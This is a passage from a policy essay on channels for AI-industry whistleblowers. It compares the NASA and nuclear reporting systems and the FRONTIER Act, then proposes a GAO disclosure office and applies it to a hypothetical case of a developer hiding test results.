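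NASA's method is much less suited to reporting an employer's misconduct. Its analysts do not investigate or verify the reports they receive. Removing names protects pilots because thousands of them fly similar aircraft, but a detailed account of an unreleased model may identify both the developer and the few people who ran a test. The FAA can offer leniency because it licenses pilots, but nobody licenses AI engineers. The president can also dismiss NASA's administrator, so the system separates reports from the regulator but not from the White House.

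Nuclear workers have a system designed for disputes with employers. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects employees of plant operators and their contractors who raise safety concerns with a manager, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or Congress. An employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within a year. The burdens of proof resemble those in the contractor statutes.

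The NRC can fine an operator for retaliation or act against its license, even if the employee never sues. It also posts inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear plant. In the 1990s, engineers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut complained that the operator was ignoring safety problems and punishing people who raised them. In October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to hire an independent, NRC-approved team to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. The reactors were already shut down, and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. In 1997 the NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine for many violations. Two of the three reactors eventually restarted.

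A regulator could impose an order like Millstone's on an AI developer found to have retaliated. The regulator's approval of the outside team would make it more credible than one the company chose alone. The permission to restart is harder to copy, because a reactor cannot legally operate without a federal license, while a developer needs no license to release a model. The NRC is also no longer insulated from the president, who dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

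### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

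The bill would require very large AI developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer counts as very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would assess how well the developer manages catastrophic risks, including those from models used only inside the company.

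**Appointment and removal.** The developer would choose its own licensed verifier. The Commerce Department would have to find an applicant independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and could revoke the license later. But the president can remove the Secretary of Commerce at will, and the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary in charge of licensing. The department also bargains directly with developers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June and lifted them after about two weeks of negotiation.

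The bill's best feature is its protection against a developer stopping a report. The verifier must send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot rewrite it first. Assessments are due at least every six months. If the verifier finds that an earlier assessment no longer holds, it must send an update within seven days. It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. State attorneys general who opt in would also receive the assessments and updates.

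The bill would let developers and members of the public confidentially report critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary "shall" review a developer's report but only "may" review one from the public. An employee who reports without the company's approval would presumably count as a member of the public, so the Under Secretary would not have to review that report.

The bill requires developers to give the verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Refusing could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The bill doesn't mention attorney-client privilege, so a developer could still try to withhold its lawyers' messages.

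The developer publishes a redacted version of each assessment. If an official thinks the redactions go too far, the Under Secretary decides the dispute within 30 days and may read the full text privately. This process is fast, but the Under Secretary would not be neutral about a passage that embarrassed the administration.

The public would get a summary and the redacted assessment within 30 days. The bill doesn't require anyone to answer an employee, and it doesn't protect employees from retaliation. It grew out of a June draft, the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which did have a part headed "Whistleblower Protections." According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft took provisions on whistleblowers and other subjects from several bipartisan bills.

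Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The draft would have overridden state laws for three years, but the introduced version sets no end date. The section would not clearly abolish state reporting channels, because it concerns disclosures by developers, not by their employees.

SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive too, but it might protect fewer reports. If California could no longer require a safety framework or incident reports, employees would have fewer violations of SB 53 to report. State attorneys general could sue under the federal act, but a lawsuit by the U.S. attorney general over the same violations would pause theirs. A White House that wanted to protect a developer could have the Justice Department file a weak case.

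Preemption may also determine whether the bill passes. Representative Chip Roy, a Republican, called it a "non-starter" when the draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The introduced text makes no exception for stricter state laws.

### Other federal proposals

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Secure AI Development Act on July 21. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an Axios report that the bill would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. A voluntary system may encourage honest companies to share near misses, but a company that wants to hide a result can choose not to report it. It is unclear from the summary whether the bill would affect state channels.

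A separate effort to create an AI Safety Board stalled in the Senate in September. Such a board's independence would depend on its powers. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. A board modeled on it would have a better constitutional case for protecting its members from presidential removal than a board that issued fines. That case would still be uncertain, because the transportation board is part of the executive branch and Trump dismissed one of its members in May 2025. A law creating a new board could leave state channels alone, since Congress does not have to stop state investigations to allow a federal one.

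Lau and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of July 17 that the White House was considering an independent body, modeled on FINRA, to vet AI models with industry input. FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members and expel those who refuse. A similar body could hire technical staff at industry salaries and test models quickly.

A FINRA-style overseer would also depend on the two parties the hypothetical engineer needs to bypass, the industry and the president. Industry members would help govern it, and courts accept private regulators only if a government agency supervises and can overrule them. In 2024 a federal appeals court said FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Since *Slaughter*, the president very likely controls the supervising agency. FINRA works alongside state securities regulators, so the model does not require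 Congress to override state AI laws, but the reported plan had no public text showing whether it would do so.

A narrower measure would help defense contractors' employees sooner. The House version of the annual defense bill, which passed 216–212, would create a Defense Department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with whistleblower protections, according to Lau and colleagues. Because the program would belong to the department, it would need a second recipient for reports outside the department.

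### A design from the working parts

Congress could combine the strongest of these features without creating a new regulator by setting up a small AI disclosure office inside the GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss alone. Section 4701 already lists the GAO as a recipient of disclosures, so contractors' employees would be protected from the start. Other AI workers would need a statute such as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with the office added to its list of recipients.

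An employee would file one report, and a secure system would deliver it simultaneously to the disclosure office and an authority that can act on it. That authority would be the Defense Department's inspector general for a defense contract, or California's attorney general for a suspected violation of SB 53. Neither recipient could recall the other's copy, and each would send a dated receipt.

If the authority did not say within 21 days whether it had opened an inquiry, the system would automatically send the report to the chair and senior minority member of each responsible committee. The 21-day limit comes from the urgent-concern procedure, but here no step would require an official's approval.

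Anyone who refused to give the overseer a record would have to enter it in a log, listing its date, author, recipients and the ground for withholding it. For a claim of executive privilege, the entry would also name the official who asserted it. The log would not include legal advice or describe what the president was considering. If no official was named, the president would not lose the privilege, but the overseer could tell Congress that nobody had claimed it.

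The federal district court in Washington would appoint a **neutral privilege reviewer**, an experienced lawyer or retired judge, to read disputed company records privately and make a recommendation. If either side objected, a judge would decide. Courts already appoint such reviewers, called special masters, in large lawsuits. Congress would need to authorize the office to ask a court to enforce a subpoena, with a committee's approval, which would address the main defect in *Walker v. Cheney*. The Senate already has a statute for enforcing its subpoenas in court, but it excludes most disputes with executive officials, so the reviewer would be most useful when the company has the record.

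Developers with federal contracts would record facts about dangerous-capability tests separately from advice. A register would list each test's date, model version and result, and who received the result. Lawyers' advice and recommendations to officials would go in other documents. The overseer could then obtain the register immediately, even while a dispute over the advice continued. A contract clause could require this without any new regulation of AI models.

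The office could not fine a developer, stop a release or order the Defense Department to withhold payment. Under *Bowsher*, an office answerable to Congress cannot be given those powers. The IG, the department and state attorneys general would keep those powers, and the office would ensure that none of them could suppress a report without being noticed.

The White House might claim that Executive Order 14438, which covers congressional requests to contractors, also covers requests from the GAO. A statute overrides an executive order, so Congress should state in law that a contractor may give test results to the GAO without waiting for instructions.

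### The hypothetical case, day by day

The table compares the design with the existing route to the Defense Department's inspector general. The deadlines in the last column are proposals, except those taken from existing law.

| Day in the hypothetical case | Existing route | Assembled design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer reports the missing results to the IG | The IG and the disclosure office both receive the report and send receipts |
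| 3 | The developer may not know that it should preserve its files | The office tells the developer to preserve the records of several tests, so that the request does not identify the engineer |
| 10 | No log is due unless a subpoena or court order requires one | The developer hands over the test register and logs any record it withholds |
| 21 | Congress knows only if the IG or the engineer has told it | If the IG has not said whether an inquiry is open, the report goes to committee leaders of both parties |
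| 30 | The IG owes the engineer no update | The office tells the engineer what each recipient has done |
| 45 | The IG and the developer may still be arguing over the lawyer's memo | The reviewer recommends which parts of the memo, if any, the developer must release |
| 90 | The IG may not have decided whether to investigate | The office publishes what the results show about the omission, without dangerous technical details |

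A determined inspector general could move faster than this design by subpoenaing the raw results in the first week. The design mainly helps when the inspector general is short of staff, has just lost their job or faces pressure from the department.

In the hypothetical case, the register would prove by day 10 that the results existed before the developer sent its report. The lawyer's memo might stay entirely private, but the finding about the omission would not depend on it. The chief executive's message to the presidential adviser would appear in the log. If the president formally asserted executive privilege, the dispute would go to a judge and could take years, but the committee would at least know the message's date and sender and who had claimed the privilege.

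The classified assessment would have to stay out of the system. The office could tell cleared committee staff that an assessment existed, if its existence was not classified, and ask the agency for secure access. Congress could also give the agency seven days to provide directions and let the committees' own security staff provide them if the agency missed the deadline. This part of the design is the most likely to fail because no court has settled whether the president alone controls how classified information reaches Congress.

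### Leaks, false reports, presidential authority and cost

Sending a report to two places increases the risk that it will leak. For test results that could help somebody build a biological weapon, a leak would be irreversible. The employee should therefore list the tests and where the company keeps them, but leave out methods and model outputs. Staff could read the most sensitive results at the developer's premises without taking copies. These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it, and committee leaders sometimes have political reasons to leak.

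False or mistaken reports are a more common problem. Engineers may misread a contract, and a rival might encourage an accusation. The office would check each allegation against the test register before publishing it, and the developer would have 30 days to respond, as companies named in an IG's audit do. Knowingly lying in an official congressional investigation is already a crime. Punishing honest mistakes would discourage the reports the system exists to collect, so an employee should need only a reasonable belief that the report is true.

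Defenders of presidential power can object that an office inside the legislative branch would supervise the executive branch's contracts and interfere with the IG. *Slaughter* gives that objection weight, because the justices thought voters should be able to hold one person responsible for how the government enforces the law. But the president would still control every enforcement decision. He could dismiss the IG, and his appointees could accept the developer's incomplete report, though they could no longer count on Congress not finding out. The objection is stronger if the office demands records from the White House, so the design starts with the company's files.

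The office would need engineers who can understand test results. They are expensive, but it would not need many, because only a few companies train the largest models. Congress could charge those companies a fee, as the FRONTIER Act would for its register of developers, and set the amount by statute so that no official could lower it as a favor. Developers would also have to maintain the test register and log withheld records. Companies that already run dangerous-capability tests should have most of that information. Smaller contractors could be exempt.
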